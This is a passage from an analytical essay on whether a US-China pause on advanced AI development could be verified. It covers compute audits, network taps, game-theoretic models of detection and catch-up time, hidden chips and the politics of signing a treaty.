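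*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes the next step, in which auditors repeat declared computations to see whether they give the same results. The auditors use computers with no outside connection, to protect the operator's secrets, and repeat only a random sample, to keep the cost down. A small sample can be enough. If auditors repeat one computation in 10,000 and a cheating operator runs 50,000 forbidden ones, they have a better than 99 per cent chance of picking at least one.

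Most of this equipment is not ready. Alexander thinks getting it ready would take one or two years. *Fides*, which describes an open-source test version of a network tap, cites a less encouraging progress report by the prototype builder Amodo Design. The company rated only four of 17 engineering tasks as active, and most of the rest as not started or not on track. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, writes that nobody yet knows whether manufacturers can produce enough secure taps that can handle so much traffic. Money is a smaller problem. Kokotajlo's team expects the first equipment to cost less than $10 billion, and later equipment to add at most 1 per cent to the price of a new data centre.

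Cameras and taps can't find undeclared sites, so the draft treaty relies on intelligence agencies, electricity use, surprise inspections and whistleblowers to find them. Its ban on research depends even more on people willing to talk, since a small team with a new idea doesn't need a large building. As with the promises on military AI, leaks would probably reveal more American cheating than Chinese.

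### How detection replaces trust

A game with invented numbers illustrates what these checks could achieve. Each country gets 4 if both show restraint and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. This is the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, in which restraint was not worthwhile however much the countries trusted each other.

Now suppose a country has probability *d* of catching a cheating rival in time. If it does, it starts racing too, and both get 2. Racing against a restrained rival is then worth 2 with probability *d* and 5 otherwise, or 5 − 3*d* on average. Restraint against a racing rival is worth 2 with probability *d* and 0 otherwise, or 2*d* on average.

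| | The rival restrains | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **This country restrains** | 4 | 2*d* |
| **This country races** | 5 − 3*d* | 2 |

If *p* is the probability that the rival restrains itself, restraint is worth 4*p* + 2*d*(1 − *p*) and racing is worth (5 − 3*d*)*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Subtracting one from the other shows that restraint is at least as good when

*p* ≥ 2(1 − *d*) / (1 + *d*)

When *d* is below 1/3, the right-hand side is greater than 1, so racing is the better choice however much a country trusts its rival. At *d* = 0.5, a country must believe there is at least a 67 per cent chance that its rival will hold back. At *d* = 0.9 the threshold is only 11 per cent, so a country can hold back even if it thinks its rival is eight times as likely to race as to hold back. Better detection reduces both the reward for cheating and the harm to the victim.

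The result depends on the value of racing alone, which people who expect the winner to dominate its rivals might set at 20 instead of 5. At 20, *d* has to reach 0.89 before restraint can be the better choice, even for a country certain that its rival will hold back. The game also leaves out false alarms, which could end an agreement that both sides were keeping.

### Why the time to respond runs out

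In the game, catching a cheat helps only if it happens "in time". Gan estimates how much time there would be, using a model in which a follower is six months behind a leader. Both pause, and then the follower secretly resumes AI development. The response window is the time the follower needs to reach the level at which the leader stopped.

The follower's progress each month has two parts:

*a* × e^(*γt*) × *r* + *δG*

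The first part is the follower's own research. Here *a* is its starting speed, and e^(*γt*) is the growth in its research capacity over *t* months. This capacity doubles every year in the main example, because compute doubles every six months and research speeds up only with the square root of compute. The factor *r* rises as AI gets better at helping with research. The second part is what the follower learns from the leader. *G* is the capability gap, and each month the follower closes a fixed share of it, *δ*, of about 10.6 per cent. This part is zero once the follower has caught up.

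Before the pause, the follower moves as fast as the leader and stays six months behind. If the leader stopped and the follower kept up that speed, it would catch up in six months. But the follower slows down as the gap closes, because about 81 per cent of its progress comes from learning from the leader and there is less left to learn. Leaving aside the growth of compute, it moves at about 60 per cent of its original speed when half the gap is left, and at 27 per cent when a tenth is left. Catching up therefore takes 12 months.

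With constant research speed, the catch-up time is ln(1 + *u*)/*δ*, where *u* is the ratio of the follower's learning from the leader to its own research when the leader stops. Dividing this by the original lead gives (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*)/*u*, which equals 2 when *u* is about 3.9. Gan took the 12-month figure from the AI Futures Project rather than deriving it from data, and worked out how much the follower would have to be learning from the leader for it to be true.

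During the pause the gap stays the same, but both countries keep adding chips. A follower that starts cheating after two years has 16 times as much compute as at the beginning, which makes its own research four times as fast, so it catches up in 5.7 months instead of 12. A leader that expected a year to respond could discover the cheating after ten months and already be behind.

Gan then asks when an agreement is worth the monitoring it requires. In his main example, each country gets 2.5 from cooperating, 3.2 from cheating successfully and 1 from an open race. A 32 per cent chance of getting caught is enough to deter cheating, by the same reasoning that gave 1/3 in the earlier game. As the window shrinks, the countries need more monitoring to keep that chance at 32 per cent. At the start, monitoring uses up 0.86 of the 1.5 that each country gains from cooperating instead of racing. By month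 18.9 it uses up the full 1.5, and after that neither country would accept it.

| Terms of the agreement | Last month in which Gan finds it supportable |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Both countries also do the same amount of safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |

Matched safety research helps by making cooperation less dangerous, and therefore more valuable compared with cheating. Gan's calculation stops applying at month 31.8. His pause lasts 36 months, so after that point it would end before a cheating follower could catch up.

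Plan A's pause lasts 60 months, more than three times as long as the main example allows. Gan's catch-up times, extended to a longer pause, suggest that monitoring at half the cost would be enough for about three years. By the end of the fifth year, the follower would need only about a month to catch up.

These dates are not forecasts. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring without evidence. He assumes that alarms are never false and that the follower would always have 12 months to respond if the leader cheated. If that window shrank too, the main agreement could last only until month 12.4. He also counts a follower as successful once it passes the paused leader, although in his example the leader would still win the race after restarting on schedule.

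Two features of Plan A would give the countries more time than they have in Gan's model. In the model, a follower cheats with its whole research programme, but under Plan A auditors would be watching nearly all of its chips. And if its rival could destroy the data centres built during the pause, a country that cheated would lose much of the compute that makes late cheating fast.

Another feature of Plan A would give them less time. Plan A calls for other companies and countries to catch up with the leader, so that nobody has a monopoly on advanced AI. In Gan's model, a follower with as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months to close a six-month gap, and the agreement is never supportable at the normal cost of monitoring. Between two countries of equal ability and compute, it can start only if a cheater would need a lead of at least about seven months to do decisive harm.

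Deterrence is also a low standard, because with a 32 per cent chance of detection, a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Cutting its chance of success to one in ten would take six times as much monitoring at the start, which would cost each country more than three times what it gains from cooperating.

The threat to restart may not be believable either. In one version, Gan assumes that a race would end in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time. The leader would rather let the follower cheat than join that race, so no amount of monitoring would deter cheating at first. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly and the threat more believable, but the agreement can be sustained only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

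### Hidden chips and better algorithms

Plan A assumes that China would hide the 1.5 per cent of its chips that nobody could trace and use them to build the most dangerous AI it could. The team worked through a scenario with a secret data centre under a hydroelectric dam, including its power supply and smuggled chips. Alexander reports the team's estimate that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. However, *Additional research for Plan A* admits to "substantial uncertainty" about covert projects and says that team members had different intuitions.

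Their estimate depends on how much a small project can do. If research speed is proportional to the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, a project with 1.5 per cent of a country's chips would do research at about 12 per cent of full speed. The estimate also depends on how complete the chip records are. The American think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for export-controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers claimed to have stock equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, more than Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's entire Horinger site. CNAS warns that the data are probably unreliable, but an inventory based on sales records would have to account for chips like these.

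Kokotajlo argues that if a small secret project could build superintelligence in two years, as some people think, the largest companies could do it in a few months with the chips they already have, so the world without an agreement would be even more dangerous. This is a good reason to prefer Plan A to an open race, but it does not reduce the danger that a hidden project poses to a country that has kept its word.

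Better algorithms cause a related problem because they reduce the number of chips a cheat needs. If they cut the computing required for a given level of ability by two-thirds every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 4 × 10²³ after five years, which is below the draft treaty's upper limit. The treaty would allow the governments to change the limits and would restrict research into better algorithms, but that research is much harder to observe than a data centre.

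Plan A would slow this kind of progress by getting most improvement from additional chips, but it would not stop researchers from sharing ideas. In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one reader called this a fatal weakness, because someone might publish a method efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. The reader wanted American and Chinese officials to work inside each other's laboratories and keep new methods secret. Another participant pointed out that both governments would then know the methods and could use them without the other finding out. Alexander agrees that no agreement between distrustful rivals could survive once ordinary university computers can train a dangerous AI, and he takes this as a reason to finish the safety work within a few decades.

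### What inspectors would learn

Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security applies to both designs. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information. Plan A reduces the problem for companies by making them publish their research, which leaves less for a spy to steal. But publication also gives a hidden project everything it needs except chips, and it does not help with data centres that serve an army or an intelligence agency. In Gan's model, doubling the cost of monitoring is enough to prevent any agreement, and that cost covers only resources, not this loss of security.

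The codes that could shut down a rival's chips would be at least as hard to accept. Beijing already suspects Nvidia's chips of containing backdoors, and Plan A would have both countries deliberately install a remote off-switch. Each might tolerate this because the other was equally exposed, but Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks that such exposure could cause a war instead of preventing one. Nuclear submarines would survive an attack, so a country that has them can wait out a false alarm, but a country that could lose its data centres at any moment has a reason to strike first.

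Friedman also argues that such a system would still require trust. Each government would have to trust the other's first declaration of its chips, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and whoever settles disputes. He is right that some trust would remain, but engineers can examine much of what would have to be trusted. Designers of network taps want each country to repeat the computations on hardware it trusts, so that neither has to rely on the other's machines. Disputes are harder, because an engineer cannot decide whether an ambiguous experiment counts as safety research or as a forbidden step towards superintelligence.

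### Whether the two governments would sign

Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist, and Trump rejected even a slowdown in September 2026. Friedman thinks fear of AI would not be enough to change this, because the two governments would still disagree about who should be ahead when the pause ended. Plan A would attract China by giving it access to American methods and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington would be least willing to make. An agreement that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Chinese leaders might also fully understand the dangers and still prefer weaker AI under their own control.

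Even a willing US president could not carry out Plan A alone. Private companies own the American data centres, Congress controls the money, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's approval, which SALT II never received. China could direct its companies more easily, but it has much less experience of independent audits and of telling foreigners the truth about military work. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which host much of the chip supply chain, would also have to cooperate, and each would want something in return.

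Plan A's authors don't expect it to happen either. According to Friedman, individual authors put its chances at between 3 and 15 per cent, and their analysis gives the agreement a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Multiplying these figures leaves roughly a 2 to 8 per cent chance that the countries reach the agreement and keep it in good order for a decade. (80,000 Hours gives slightly higher odds, of 5 to 20 per cent, for Plan A or something like it.)

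Kokotajlo now wishes the scenario had begun with American regulation and brought in China later. For example, Washington could require AI companies to use 80 per cent of their computing for customers and 20 per cent for research and training, which he thinks now take about half. He guesses this would slow American progress by 25 to 50 per cent. Like ChinaTalk, he expects Chinese progress to slow as well. Washington could enforce this rule without inspecting anything in China, though it would have to accept that China might catch up a little.

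Friedman would also start smaller, with limited obligations that either country could withdraw from after giving notice. These would include notifications, crisis hotlines, human control over nuclear weapons, common tests for catastrophic abilities, supervised visits to civilian data centres, and looser export controls in return for compliance. Scher and colleagues likewise propose to reach their treaty in stages. The United States and China have promised to keep nuclear weapons under human control and agreed to set up a channel for incidents, but neither has yet let the other's inspectors into a data centre.
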